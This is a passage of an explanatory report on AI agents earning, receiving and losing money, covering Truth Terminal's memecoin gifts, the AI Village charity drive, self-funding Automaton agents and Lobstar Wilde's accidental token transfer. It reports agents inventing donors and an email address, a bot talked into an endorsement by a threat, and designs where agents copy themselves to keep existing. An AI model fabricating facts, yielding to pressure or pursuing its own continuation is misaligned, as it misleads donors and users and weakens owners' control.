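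Ayrey had custody of the bot's money, so nobody could trick it into sending any. But anyone could try to talk it into an endorsement, and for someone with a large holding of GOAT, an endorsement was worth far more than the bot's bitcoin. The online magazine Pirate Wires reported in March 2025 that the bot had once posted about a token because an account threatened to throw the bot into a bathtub with a microwave.

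### What the gifts were worth on paper

A token's market value is the number of tokens in existence times the last price. GOAT launched at a market value of $4,000, according to Squiffs, and had reached $19 million when the endorsement became news. The table gives its later values and the paper value of the bot's wallet.

| Date | GOAT's market value | Bot's wallet, on paper | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
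| 14 October 2024 | over $150 million | about $300,000 | Protos; amistrongeryet for the wallet |
| 15 October | $225 million | | Protos |
| 15 or 16 October | over $300 million | about $656,000 | Arkham |
| 20 October | about $520 million | $1.0 million | Lazar |
| 25 October | about $700 million | $1.35 million | Lazar |
| Later peak | $1.3 billion | | Pirate Wires |

The market values for 20 and 25 October are Lazar's prices (52 and 70 cents) multiplied by GOAT's supply of roughly a billion tokens. The wallet values for those dates count only the bot's GOAT.

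The wallet held about 1.93 million GOAT on 15 October and about the same number ten days later, so practically all of the increase came from the price, not from new gifts of GOAT. Those tokens would have cost about $8 at the launch price. Whoever sent them may have bought them later for more, but even when all GOAT together was worth $19 million, they would have cost only about $37,000.

The price also depended on people believing that an AI was writing the posts. Lazar recorded that it plummeted when someone spotted a spelling error and concluded that Truth Terminal must be human, although language models can make spelling mistakes too. The price then recovered and reached a new high of 85 cents.

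Some people in the industry saw a business model in this. Blockworks' *An absurdist AI bot sparked a viral memecoin. Welcome to the future?* argued that AI attracts too much attention and too little money, and that memecoins turn attention into money. Hardly any of that money reaches the AI, though. By the count in Blockworks' timeline, Ayrey and the bot together held about 0.3% of all GOAT, and traders held the rest. Everything Ayrey and the bot held had been given to them. Ayrey complained to Agnew that a lot of people were making a lot of money from the output of what was "basically" a baby.

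### Why people sent tokens to the wallet

GOAT's success attracted imitators. Less than two weeks after GOAT launched, Truth Terminal's wallet held more than 300 different tokens, most of them without any real value, according to Blockworks' *GOAT is no longer Truth Terminal's largest holding*. The article compared the wallet to a billboard. Many people were watching its address on the public ledger, so anyone who had made a coin could advertise it to them by sending some there. Arkham also suspected that the smaller holdings came from people marketing their coins.

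Suppose a coin's creator owns 10 million tokens priced at a tenth of a cent, worth $10,000 on paper, and sends a million of them, worth $1,000, to the famous wallet. If the attention raises the price by just over 11%, the remaining nine million are worth as much as the original ten. If the bot endorses the coin and the price doubles, they are worth $18,000. Unlike an advertiser who pays in cash, the creator loses only tokens that nobody wanted if the promotion fails.

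Pirate Wires described the senders as a mix of scammers and fans who made thousands of memecoins in the bot's honour and donated some, hoping the visibility would raise their value. This worked for at least one coin, Fartcoin, another joke from Truth Terminal's posts, which reached a market value of $2.4 billion in January 2025. Many of the fans presumably both liked the bot and wanted to get rich, and the public ledger does not record which motive came first.

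The practice is older than AI agents. In August 2020 the anonymous creator of a memecoin called Shiba Inu said he had given half of all the coins to Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of Ethereum, who had not asked for them. *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?* (McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021) reports the creator's reasoning that the coin would grow and survive as long as Buterin didn't sell. The gift attached a famous name to the coin and kept half the supply off the market for as long as Buterin left it untouched.

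Truth Terminal's July plan to sell a token only to people who had engaged with it enough may have influenced its audience in a similar way. Squiffs reported that users began "farming" interactions with the account to qualify. Some of the apparent affection for the bot in summer 2024 was therefore speculation on a token it never launched.

### Why the wallet's value was not money

People trade most new memecoins through a pool, a smart contract that holds both the token and money. Anyone can put tokens in and take money out, or the reverse. A formula sets the price, so the seller doesn't have to find a buyer.

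Call the number of tokens in the pool x and the number of dollars y. (In practice the pool usually holds another cryptocurrency instead of dollars.) The price of a token is y/x, and the contract keeps x times y constant. If somebody sells d tokens, the pool then holds x + d of them, so the dollars in it have to fall to xy/(x + d). The seller receives the difference:

y − xy/(x + d) = y·d/(x + d)

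Suppose a pool holds 10 million tokens and $10 million, so each token costs $1. A holder with another 10 million tokens has $10 million on paper. If the holder sells them all, the pool pays out 10 million × $10 million / 20 million, or $5 million. The pool is left with 20 million tokens and $5 million, so the price is now 25 cents. The holder has received half of the paper value, and everyone else's tokens have lost three quarters of their value.

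The damage depends on the size of the sale compared with the pool. The seller gets a fraction x/(x + d) of the paper value. For the same pool, ignoring fees:

| Tokens sold | Paper value | Cash received | Fall in price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | $100,000 | $99,000 | 2% |
| 1 million | $1 million | $909,000 | 17% |
| 10 million | $10 million | $5 million | 75% |
| 100 million | $100 million | $9.1 million | 99% |

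No sale, however large, can bring in more than the $10 million in the pool. Selling in small batches brings in the same total unless other people buy in between.

By this measure, Truth Terminal's GOAT was fairly good money. The bot held about 0.2% of the supply of a widely traded token. If the main pool held 20 million GOAT and an equal value in dollars, selling all 1.93 million would have brought in about 91% of the paper value. Lazar also thought the bot could probably have sold a good part of its holding without moving the price much. A suitable server might cost $5 an hour, so $915,000 would have paid to run the model continuously for almost 21 years.

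Fans searched the logs of the conversations between the two Claudes and found an outline for a token, half of which was to go to someone called Tim. Somebody then created the token, SCOOP, and sent half the supply to Truth Terminal. That holding was worth over $7 million on the morning Blockworks reported it, and $4.4 million by the time the newsletter went out. Even at the lower value, SCOOP was the bot's largest holding, ahead of GOAT.

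If SCOOP's pool held a tenth of the supply, selling the bot's half would have brought in a sixth of its paper value, or about $1.2 million at the morning price, and cut the token's price by 97%. The pool size is a guess, but nobody can sell half the supply of a new memecoin at anything like the market price.

A memecoin's price can fall sharply when a recipient sells, as Buterin's case shows. In May 2021 he gave about 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins, along with other memecoins, to a COVID relief fund in India, a gift worth an estimated $1.2 billion on paper. Shiba Inu fell by 33%, and the head of the exchange Crypto.com told McGregor and colleagues that the fund would probably get much less than that, because the market was too thin to absorb so many coins. Buterin also sold some of the tokens himself. The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens* reported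 that Dogelon Mars, another coin that people had given him, fell by 73% that day.

But the $60 million was real. Joke tokens from strangers can become real money if the recipient is willing to sell them and accept the anger of other holders, some of whom lashed out at Buterin online. An agent that needs to pay for servers faces an awkward choice, because people send it tokens expecting it to hold and promote them, and the first large sale gives them a reason to stop.

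Ayrey did not sell at first. He planned to move the bot's wallet to a legal entity, and he said in October 2024 that he would leave its holdings alone until there was a transparent way to make decisions about them, according to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal Founder*. He had 1.25 million GOAT of his own, also from gifts, and had given some away to friends and AI researchers. He had made no trades since the hype began because he thought he knew too much about how the bot worked for it to be fair.

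This was decent of him, since a person who approves the posts could easily buy a coin before an endorsement and sell it afterwards. It also meant that the GOAT covered none of the bot's expenses. When newspapers were reporting the bot's first million, it was presumably still running on Andreessen's bitcoin and any money Ayrey put in himself.

### The hack

At the end of October, hackers also made money from the bot's fame. Thuo (2024), in *Truth Terminal founder's X account hacked to promote 'Infinite Backrooms (IB)' token*, reported that they had taken over Ayrey's personal X account and used it to advertise a fake memecoin, IB. They apparently used a SIM swap, in which an attacker gets a mobile company to move the victim's phone number to a new SIM card and then receives the victim's login codes.

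IB reached a market value of $25 million and then lost 98% of it. The hackers made about $600,000, or 2.4% of the peak, which suggests how little cash a high market value can represent. That was still nearly as much as the bot's whole wallet had been worth on paper two weeks earlier, and the hackers could spend it. Ayrey later told Pirate Wires that the culprit was a man in Australia who was "pissing all the money away in online casinos".

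The hackers needed only Ayrey's account, because buyers trusted him to speak for the bot. They didn't need access to the bot or the key to its wallet. Ayrey's control protected the bot's funds but also made him the obvious target. The hackers' method was roughly the one an unscrupulous operator would use: create a token, keep a large share, promote it through a famous account and sell.

### The foundation and the Fartcoin sale

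Tokens kept arriving, and by January 2025 the wallet held more than 500 kinds, worth $43 million on paper, according to CryptoRank, a cryptocurrency news aggregator. That is 860 times what Andreessen gave, but the estimate is rough and secondhand, and CryptoRank warned that selling the tokens would more or less kill the projects behind them.

That month Ayrey announced a foundation to hold the bot's wallets and intellectual property. According to ChainCatcher's *Truth Terminal established a foundation and completed off-exchange trading of FARTCOIN*, he saw it as a short-term solution and ultimately wanted Truth Terminal to become an autonomous entity. The foundation would also provide legal help and development work. Ayrey had assembled a council of what CoinGape called highly ethical humans to serve as the bot's agents, advocates and training data. Pirate Wires reported that the foundation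 lets the bot enter contracts with the help of human custodians.

This moved custody from one man to a group, which is an improvement if the group is independent of him. It did not give the bot control of the money, which may have been for the best. Ayrey told Pirate Wires that Truth Terminal had taken to offering him all its memecoin money, and a model that gives its money away would be bad at preserving the funds it needs to keep running.

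In early January, Ayrey and the bot's "financial committee" discussed how to manage the wallet without upsetting the market. They decided to sell part of the Fartcoin holding over the counter, which means agreeing on a price privately with a buyer instead of trading through the pool. The buyer was anonymous. Jakobson reported in *Truth Terminal Founder Sells its Fartcoin Holdings to Secure AI’s Future* that Ayrey said the sale was on condition that the tokens be "held responsibly". This condition seems hard to enforce.

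BeInCrypto's *FARTCOIN Price Plummets as Terminal of Truths Dumps $25 Million* valued the sale at $25 million and reported a 13% fall in Fartcoin's price over 24 hours. The $25 million may be the tokens' market value rather than what the buyer paid, since people who buy large amounts privately usually want a discount. The sale put no tokens into the pool, so by the formula the price should not have moved. Traders were presumably reacting to the news that their gifts, which they had expected to stay in the bot's wallet, could be sold. CryptoRank likewise concluded that there are humans who can sell what AI agents' wallets hold.

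If the $25 million figure is roughly right, it was by far the largest sum anyone had cashed out on behalf of an AI system, and 500 times the bitcoin grant. It is much less clear what the money paid for. Pirate Wires wrote that the bot had endorsed GOAT partly to raise money for buying its own data centre and planting forests, but Ayrey does not appear to have published accounts showing that either happened. By March 2025 he had added a filter to reduce the bot's dealings with cryptocurrency and was working on Upward Spiral, a research lab that aims to teach AI models kinder values.

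CoinGape reported that in another January trade, a large holder swapped 902,374 Fartcoin, worth $1.2 million, for 3.07 million GOAT. CoinGape's headline attributed the trade to Truth Terminal, but Lookonchain, the blockchain tracker it cited, described the trader only as a "whale". The figures imply a price of $1.33 for Fartcoin and 39 cents for GOAT, which had lost about 44% of its value since 25 October.

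### What was left by 2026

No public account from 2026 seems to show what the foundation still holds, or whether Truth Terminal has come any closer to controlling it. Rabbit (2026), in *What Is Fartcoin?*, a guide on a cryptocurrency trading site, put Fartcoin 92% below its peak of $2.48, or at about 20 cents. A holder who sold near $1.33 in January 2025 therefore got more than six times what the same tokens would have fetched at that later price. The foundation's sale annoyed some traders, but it left the bot better off financially than holding the tokens would have.

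Memecoins unrelated to AI collapsed too. In January 2026, Roberts (2026) listed losses of 91% for Dogwifhat and 93% for the official Trump coin. Fartcoin's connection with a chatbot had helped make it popular but did not slow its fall.

Other developers tried to reproduce deliberately what had happened to Truth Terminal by accident. Zerebro was an AI system designed to spread its own content and to draw on the infinite backrooms. *Memes, Markets, and Machines* (2024), the paper that presents it, cites the GOAT endorsement as proof that text from an AI can have real economic effects. The claim is true, but GOAT was one success among thousands of tokens, and later tokens mostly had small or brief effects. IB lost almost all its value within days, though it was a fraud from the beginning. SCOOP lost more than a third of its value in less than a day.

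By May 2026 the wider market in tokens for AI agents was small, and one project held most of its value. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a survey of how AI agents use blockchains, examined 13 projects with listed tokens and found that Virtuals Protocol was worth $409 million, about 90% of their combined market value. Virtuals is a platform on which agents can trade with one another, so this value was in the platform's token rather than any one agent's. The other 12 projects' tokens were worth about $45 million in total, and most tokens for particular applications were worth less than $1 million. All 13 together were worth about two thirds of what GOAT alone had been worth on 25 October 2024.

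An agent doesn't need much money, though. Suppose a token has a market value of $200,000, and an agent and the trading pool each hold 5% of the supply. The agent's share is worth $10,000 on paper but would sell for $5,000, enough to pay for almost a year and a half of the hypothetical agent that costs $9.20 a day on Claude Fable 5.2. The agent could do this only once, because the sale would cut the token's price by three quarters, and the people who had sent the tokens could see the sale.

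## Spring 2025: four agents raise $1,984 for charity

On 2 April 2025, AI Digest, a small team that shows the public what current AI can do, told four AI agents to choose a charity together and raise as much money for it as they could. By 9 May they had raised $1,984, which went directly to two charities. Each agent had its own computer, so it could write posts, send emails and open some accounts by itself, all of which Fall and Ayrey had done for their chatbots. The agents still needed a lot of help, and most of the money seems to have come from people watching them.

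### The AI Village

AI Digest belongs to Sage, an American charity. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, suggested the project to Sage in August 2024. In *Season 1 Recap*, AI Digest's account of the campaign, Tekofsky describes Kokotajlo's idea as 100 agents, each with its own computer and goal, streamed live to the public. AI Digest began with four agents and one shared goal.

The first four agents were Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o. AI Digest kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet for the whole campaign and replaced the other three as newer models came out. According to AI Digest's timeline, GPT-4.1 replaced GPT-4o on 15 April, o3 replaced o1 on 16 April, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24 April.

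In *The AI Village*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, AI Digest's director, Adam Binksmith, explained how the agents work. At each step, the model receives a screenshot of its computer and replies with an action, such as moving the mouse, clicking or typing. Each agent also keeps written notes, which it has to shorten when they get too long. The notes are all it retains from earlier days, so a mistake in them can last for weeks.

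The agents shared a group chat, and anyone watching on the website could write in it. The agents ran for about two hours a day on weekdays. Tekofsky says the campaign lasted 30 days, while the timeline lists 38 because it includes weekends.

The agents chose Helen Keller International, which gives vitamin A supplements to young children. GPT-4o had preferred the World Wildlife Fund, but the others found the research of GiveWell, which estimates how much good charities do per dollar, impressive. The agents set a target of $3,500, their figure for the cost of saving one child's life.

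### What worked and what didn't

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did most of the useful work. It opened a page on JustGiving, a charity fundraising website. It set up an X account and posted there regularly, took questions from the public, sent out a press release and wrote an appeal on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site.

JustGiving suited the agents because it passes donations through to the charity, so they didn't need a bank account. They didn't need the charity's approval either. Their second JustGiving page, *Claude's fundraiser for Malaria Consortium*, carries a notice that the charity had neither consented to the appeal nor reviewed it. The agents opened this page for supporters in the EU, who could not donate to the first one because of restrictions on cross-border gifts. Its separate $3,500 target brought the combined goal to $7,000.

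The first page, *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International* on JustGiving, names the organiser only as Claude Sonnet and makes an ordinary appeal in the first person. A visitor who had never heard of the model could have taken the organiser for a human volunteer. The second page introduces the fundraisers as a team of AI agents.

The rest of the publicity reached few people. The X account had 177 followers on 23 April. The agents posted an appeal on the EA Forum on the last day of the campaign, and three weeks later it had no upvotes. The appeal put the cost of vitamin A at about $1 per child per year but mistakenly said that $100 would protect about 67 children, apparently because the agent writing it had divided by the $1.50 price of a malaria treatment.

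The agents failed at some tasks because websites try to keep bots out. When they divided up the social networks, o1 was assigned Reddit, where it had to earn enough "karma" from comments to be allowed to post in the relevant groups. Reddit suspended its account for being a bot before it had earned enough. Claude 3.5 Sonnet met an "I'm not a robot" box when it tried to open a JustGiving account. Viewers told it to tick the box, but it would not claim to be human, according to AI Digest's profile *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. A language model wrote the narratives in AI Digest's agent profiles, and AI Digest warns that they may contain errors. It is unclear whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet met the same check when it opened its account, or whether a human dealt with it.

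Many of the other failures involved routine office tasks. AI Digest's *o1* describes six days of attempts to send one email with a press release attached. When o1 was writing to the Swiss newspaper *Blick*, Gmail kept treating the subject line as part of the address. All the agents had trouble sharing files. GPT-4.1 tried the same broken link about 40 times, according to AI Digest's *GPT-4.1*. Gemini 2.5 Pro eventually got a banner image to the others by uploading it to LimeWire, a file-sharing service.

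The agents also made up information they didn't have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet decided to thank the donors by email, since thanks encourage people to give again. It wrote the whole message, then made up an address to send it to. When Binksmith asked o1 about the "major donors" in its fundraising strategy, o1 invented three philanthropists and a family foundation. When people doubted this, it replied that it could not confirm anyone's identity. There is no sign that the invented donors were mentioned outside the chat, but a less closely watched agent might have put them in an appeal.

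GPT-4o spent days trying to set up a cryptocurrency wallet for donations. AI Digest's *GPT-4o* reports that the agent got stuck on the screen for choosing a PIN, then switched to another brand of wallet and installed it. There is no record of a donation to either wallet. If one had arrived, the key would have been on the agent's computer, so the agent could perhaps have held and spent the money itself, although AI Digest would still have controlled the computer.

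### What humans did for the agents

AI Digest gave the agents Google accounts, which they could also use to sign in to other websites. It didn't give them the passwords, because typing one would have shown it to everyone watching the stream. An agent that got logged out therefore had to wait for a person to log it back in.

The operators also managed the agents' work. The agents spent so much time writing planning documents and progress trackers that AI Digest had to urge them to do something else. Zak Miller, who built the Village, talked Claude 3.5 Sonnet through sharing a document ("just add the email addresses, nothing else"). GPT-4o kept pausing itself for no apparent reason, and its replacement, GPT-4.1, was so unhelpful to the others that the operators asked it to go to sleep. Replacing weak agents was also a form of help, since an agent acting alone has nobody to swap in a better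 model when it gets stuck.

Viewers also helped. The agents did not realise that the thank-you message had a made-up address, and that debugging could not get it delivered, until a viewer told them. Other viewers wasted the agents' time with requests for video games, cat videos, maths lessons in Spanish and an OnlyFans page. Binksmith wrote in *How the AI Village works* (2026) that this generation of agents had needed "hand-holding to get anywhere". AI Digest closed the chat to the public in August 2025, once newer models could manage without viewers' help.

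The people in the public chat who fixed the agents' problems were also part of the audience being asked to donate, so the campaign can't show what the agents would have raised alone.

### When the money came in

When the campaign closed, the Helen Keller International page had raised $1,481 from 17 supporters and the Malaria Consortium page $503 from nine. Together they raised 28% of their combined goal, an average of $76 per supporter. The agents put the cost of vitamin A at $1 per child per year, so the $1,481 would cover almost 1,500 children for a year.

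The agents' notes contain a few earlier totals.

| Date | Helen Keller International | Malaria Consortium | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | $0 | | $0 |
| about 14 April | | | $355 |
| about 15 April | | | $400 |
| 23 April | $1,451 | $253 | $1,704 |
| 9 May | $1,481 | $503 | $1,984 |

The totals for mid-April come from the last notes of GPT-4o and o1 and may have been a few days out of date. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recorded a combined total of $1,678 for 23 April, but its figures for the two charities add up to $1,704.

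The agents raised about $81 a day up to 23 April and less than $18 a day after that. Helen Keller International received only $30 more, from one supporter, in the last 16 days. Nearly all the later donations went to the newer Malaria Consortium page, and without it the campaign would have nearly stopped in its third week. More capable models had joined by then, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still posting. The most likely explanation is that most viewers who wanted to give had already done so.

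A few people made a large difference to totals this small. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's notes list four gifts to Malaria Consortium by 23 April: £20, £100, $40 and €50. The £100 gift was about half of the page's total at that point. A viewer had also offered to match donations at 200%, up to $60, but it is unclear whether the viewer paid.

### Why people gave

Two of those four donors left messages, "Good work, agents!" and "Good job Claude!" Neither donor mentioned malaria. Two messages are not much evidence, but they fit the operators' view. In *More capable AI, less money raised*, Tekofsky (2026) wrote that people watching the agents' progress had been the main source of donations, and that losing this audience was the main reason a repeat in 2026 raised only $510.

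One observer suspected that some of the money came from pity. Binksmith gave a similar but kinder explanation on The Cognitive Revolution. He thought people helped the agents because they liked them, and that it was endearing to watch something that seemed intelligent struggle towards a goal. The comment he heard most often about the Village was that the agents were cute. If he is right, the agents' incompetence may have helped the campaign, because viewers would have had less reason to cheer on an agent that opened a page and sent emails competently.

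The choice of charities must have mattered too. GiveWell's recommendations are popular with effective altruists, and the Village's audience probably included many of them. Some may have donated money through the agents' pages that they would otherwise have given to similar charities, in which case the agents increased total donations by less than $1,984. There was no comparison group, such as four unknown humans with the same pages and the same two hours a day. When a reader asked how such a group would have done, the operators had no prediction.

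It is also unclear whether people who gave to this fundraiser would fund agents themselves. The donors knew an AI was asking, and they gave $76 on average, much more than a joke tip. But they were paying for children's medicine, and they could trust JustGiving to deliver the money. An agent that asks for help with its server bill offers donors neither a charitable cause nor a trusted platform to handle the payment.

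### What the campaign cost

Binksmith estimated in mid-2025 that the models cost about $3,000 a month to run. The operators put the total at about $3,700 with servers and other infrastructure. At those rates, the 38-day campaign cost between $3,700 and $4,600, roughly twice what the agents raised. These figures are approximate because the estimates date from shortly after the campaign, when the line-up of models was different. They also leave out staff, who cost far more than the computing. AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers and demos, including the Agent Village*, an appeal for funding, asked for $800,000 to keep the team of three and all its projects going for a year, including $50,000 for running models.

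The Village's figures allow a rough test of whether gifts on this scale could support an agent. If the agents had kept the $1,984, it would have paid for another 16 to 20 days of models and servers. In the runway formula, their income r was $52 a day and their cost c was $99 to $122 a day, so gifts would have covered about half of it. As a demonstration, the Village doesn't need to pay for itself, and AI Digest never presented it as an efficient way to raise money.

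Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have covered its own running costs, on average, if it could have raised the same money alone. It did most of the work that plausibly brought in donations, and a quarter of the four agents' running cost was only $25 to $30 a day, less than the average daily donations. By the end, though, donations had fallen below $18 a day, which was too little even for one agent. The audience had also come to watch four agents make mistakes together, and might not have come for one.

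Kokotajlo and Binksmith were both interested in letting agents cover their own costs. In *My pitch for the AI Village*, Kokotajlo suggested giving each agent an account for viewers' tips, which it could spend on more computing or on hiring people. The essay includes a fictional future in which small donors give the agents six figures a year by early 2026, more than their original backers provide. Binksmith's idea was a basic income that would cover a few hours a day, and agents would earn the money for any extra hours.

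A few large donors to AI Digest covered the Village's running costs. Besides Kokotajlo's $100,000, the funding appeal lists an expected $100,000 from the Foresight Institute, $71,700 that Joel Becker directed to the project from a grants budget, and $25,000 from Erik Jenner. The four sums total almost $300,000, about 150 times what the agents raised for charity. Becker wrote that he valued the Village as science, and Jenner wanted to learn about the models' psychology. Such donors are in effect paying the people at AI Digest for information about agents.

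That summer, AI Digest held a contest to see which agent's merchandise shop could make the most profit. An agent can't easily open a shop by itself, because the payment companies Binksmith looked into wanted a verified account or a scan of an identity document, so there had to be a "legal human" behind it. According to AI Digest's timeline, the winner, Claude Opus 4, made $126 in three weeks, enough to run the four agents for little more than a day.

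## Early 2026: owners give agents a starting balance and tell them to survive

In early 2026, some owners gave AI agents starting sums of $20 to $50,000 and told them to support themselves. Many of these agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that keeps a language model working on its owner's computer, with access to files, accounts and messages. Although the money came from owners rather than strangers, these cases show what agents did once they had seed capital.

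### Automaton

Automaton, which the developer Sigil Wen released in February 2026, is free software for running an agent that pays for its own computing. "If it cannot pay, it stops existing" is part of the definition in the documentation, Conway Research's *Automaton*. The cycle works as follows:

1. The owner installs the program, which creates a cryptocurrency wallet and asks for a name and a "genesis prompt", the agent's first instruction.
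2. The owner adds money.
3. The agent spends it on Conway Cloud, which rents out servers and models in exchange for stablecoins, cryptocurrency tokens designed to stay at $1. Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication, reported that Conway Cloud requires no account or identity check.
4. At each step, the software sends the model its credit balance along with its history, and the model chooses an action.
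5. When credits run low, the software switches to a cheaper model and drops non-essential tasks. When they are nearly gone, it uses the model as little as possible and looks for any source of income. At zero, the agent stops.
6. A successful agent can rent another server, put money in a new wallet, write a genesis prompt for a copy of itself and start it.

The fifth step extends the runway, but it leaves the agent with a weaker model just when it most needs a customer.

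*Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on whether such agents are feasible, describes a similar design in which an agent copies itself once its capital exceeds a set budget. In one arrangement, each copy keeps everything it earns, so the parent's payment is a gift that shortens the time the parent can keep running.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many automatons covered their costs. An article reposted by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC put the number of registered agents at over 18,000 within days, but an agent can register without ever finding a customer. The agents' wallets are on a public ledger, but the ones with income are hard to count because a customer's payment looks the same there as a top-up from the owner.

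Wen's account doesn't settle the question. According to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, thousands of agents were running, and he maxed out his credit cards buying server credits, $1,000 at a time, that they used up within minutes. This shows there was demand for computing, but the agents may have been paying for it out of their owners' deposits. Wen was vague about which agents were making money, saying that one with a profitable method would keep it secret, as a human trader would. That is plausible, but it makes the claim that some were making money impossible to check.

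An automaton called Fortune Cat reported on its first 230 hours in *Surviving as an AI Agent*, a post by Tiphis. It had about $7.61 left. The post lists four "revenue models that actually work", starting with writing articles for tips, but gives no income from any of them, and it ends with a request for tips. Fortune Cat had also started 371 child agents, or one every 37 minutes, and all of them had stopped. They were short-lived workers for tasks of up to four hours, and none appears to have supported itself. Some stopped early because Fortune Cat had given them too little money.

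Build or Die, a similar platform where a deposit pays for each agent, keeps a public list of stopped agents called *The Graveyard*. By mid-May, it had 66 entries, each with an epitaph. Of the first 20, the site labels six as having exhausted their budgets and five as killed by their users, and it gives no cause for the rest. One agent ran for 950 cycles without a customer, according to its epitaph. Another got stuck because its commands would not execute, a problem that more money would not have solved. The list shows that owners sometimes lost patience before the money ran out, but it can't give a failure rate because it leaves out agents that are still running.

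### Lobstar Wilde

The same month, Nik Pash gave an OpenClaw agent called Lobstar Wilde $50,000 in cryptocurrency, an account on X and the tools to trade tokens. Pash, writing as pashpashpash, said in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend* that he told the agent to be itself and have fun. Whale Alert's *AI trading bot Lobstar Wilde accidentally sent ~53M LOBSTAR* (2026) instead gives a financial goal, turning the $50,000 into $1 million.

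The agent attracted thousands of followers within hours, and strangers created a memecoin, LOBSTAR, in its honour. They sent the agent 5% of the supply and directed the trading fees to its wallet, where it could spend them immediately.

Lobstar Wilde began giving money to people who begged for help on X. It would buy a few hundred dollars' worth of LOBSTAR, send it to them and post a cutting remark. Pash called this "a self-sustaining machine powered by charity and humiliation". The posts drew attention to the token, people traded it, and the fees went back into the wallet.

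On 22 February the agent stopped responding. Its history contained a tool name longer than the model provider's 200-character limit, and because OpenClaw sends the history with every request, the provider rejected each one. OpenClaw normally summarises a long history after prompting the model to save important facts to a file, but this requires a working model. Pash had to start a new session.

The agent's files survived, including the description of its personality and its notes on its tools. Pash told it to read its old conversations, and it resumed its habit of sending tokens to beggars. But it had never written down that it already held 5% of all LOBSTAR.

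An X user called treasure David then asked for 4 SOL, about $320 in the Solana blockchain's currency. According to SolanaFloor, he said his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed treatment. The agent bought about $300 of LOBSTAR and only then checked its balance. It mistook the 52 million tokens in its balance for the ones it had just bought, and sent them all.

ForkLog reported a different theory from another X user, that the agent meant to send 52,439 tokens but misread a number by a factor of a thousand. Pash's explanation is more convincing because he had access to the logs and his version explains why the agent sent everything it had. Under the other theory, a thousand times the intended gift would have to equal the agent's entire holding by coincidence.

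The tokens were worth about $250,000 at the time of the transfer and later more than $420,000, according to Oramas (2026), in *AI Trading Bot Accidentally Donates $250K in Memecoins to X User*. The recipient got only about $40,000 for them because there were too few buyers for so many tokens. Oramas implies that he sold all of them, while Whale Alert says he sold some. He received about 125 times what he had asked for. The agent could hardly have sold the tokens for much more, so in cash terms it probably lost less than the $50,000 it started with.

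The mistake made Lobstar Wilde more famous, and people traded the token more. Pash wrote that the wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the day, but he didn't say how much was spendable currency and how much was tokens valued at their last price. The agent kept giving money away, paying several strangers $500 each for small tasks, such as sitting at the Lincoln Memorial for half an hour without a phone. It refused to pay three people who had faked their evidence.

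Nobody had hacked the agent, and the stranger had told the story only to get $320. Truth Terminal couldn't have had this kind of accident, because Ayrey had to make its payments himself. Pash let his agent make its own payments, and nothing checked the size of a transfer. A fixed limit in the wallet software would have blocked this transfer, regardless of what was in the model's memory.

### Owners and agents who published their accounts

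Lobstar Wilde's income came from traders. Other owners wanted their agents to sell something, and a few of these owners or their agents published figures.

| Agent | Starting money | Period | Money in | Stated costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sami | $600 | 79 days | $50 | about $2,370 |
| Four radio stations | $20 each | about six months | a few hundred dollars in total | none given |
| Earendel | $50 | 7 days | $880 | none given |
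| Felix | $1,000 | about a month | $75,000 in sales, $90,000 in cryptocurrency | about $1,500 |

The agent sami started on 27 March with $600 and 27 days to become self-sustaining, according to its post *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026). In the first four days it submitted code for four bounties worth up to $375, but the project offering them disappeared from the web. In another early post, sami wrote that it had spent 85% of its budget on just existing.

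The agent's later account, *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned* by samiopenlife, records only one paid job, a bot the agent built for a client in the second week. Two publishing sites suspended its accounts, and it lost every bid it made on a marketplace for agents. The $2,370 is exactly 79 times its daily budget of $30, so it may be the budgeted amount rather than measured spending. At that rate the original $600 would have lasted 20 days, so somebody must have added about $1,770, but the account doesn't identify them. It ends with a request for readers to buy a $5 set of essays, which would pay for four more hours of operation.

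By sami's own figures, outside money covered about 98% of its costs for the first 79 days. Five months after the launch, Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* reported that sami had survived by freelancing, which those figures contradict for at least that early period.

The radio stations belonged to Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that sets AI agents to run businesses. It gave four models $20 each and told each to develop a radio personality and turn a profit. Barrett Media (2026) reported that the only real sponsorship any of them found was worth $45, and that Claude spent its station's budget on protest songs. Even if the stations' total income was $400, each took in about 55 cents a day.

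Andon Labs has had better results with shops. After a year, its vending-machine agent had become so good that co-founder Lukas Petersson said he doubted humans could do much better, according to Fortune (2026). A vending machine has passing customers and stock they already want, whereas a new radio station has to find an audience first.

Earendel's owner gave it $50 and the goal of earning $750 for a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. It wrote collections of chatbot prompts, designed them as PDFs and built a website to sell them. Its owner, itsMeBennyB (2026), reported in *I gave my AI agent $50* that it made $880.30 from 26 sales in a week. The agent had barely passed $25 by the fifth day, but then a few people paid far more than the $12 minimum for the main product, including one who paid $185.

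Even if all 26 buyers had bought that product, they would have owed only $312 at the minimum price. At least $568, or about two thirds of the money, was therefore a gift. The owner likewise wrote that people were "voting for the experiment, not just buying a PDF". He had publicised the experiment in a Reddit post with more than 200,000 views, approved the agent's tweets and dealt with the checks that websites use to keep bots out. Because an agent can buy its first computer only once, it can hardly count on such sales for a steady income.

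Felix is the strongest example of an agent business that earned more than it cost. Nat Eliason, a writer and entrepreneur, gave it $1,000, and it made $14,718 in three weeks, according to *Full Tutorial* (Yang, 2026). Overnight, Felix wrote its first product, a $29 guide to setting up OpenClaw, and put it on a website. It then opened a marketplace for instructions that other people's agents could use. By about the end of March, it had made $177,417 in total revenue, according to The Next New Thing.

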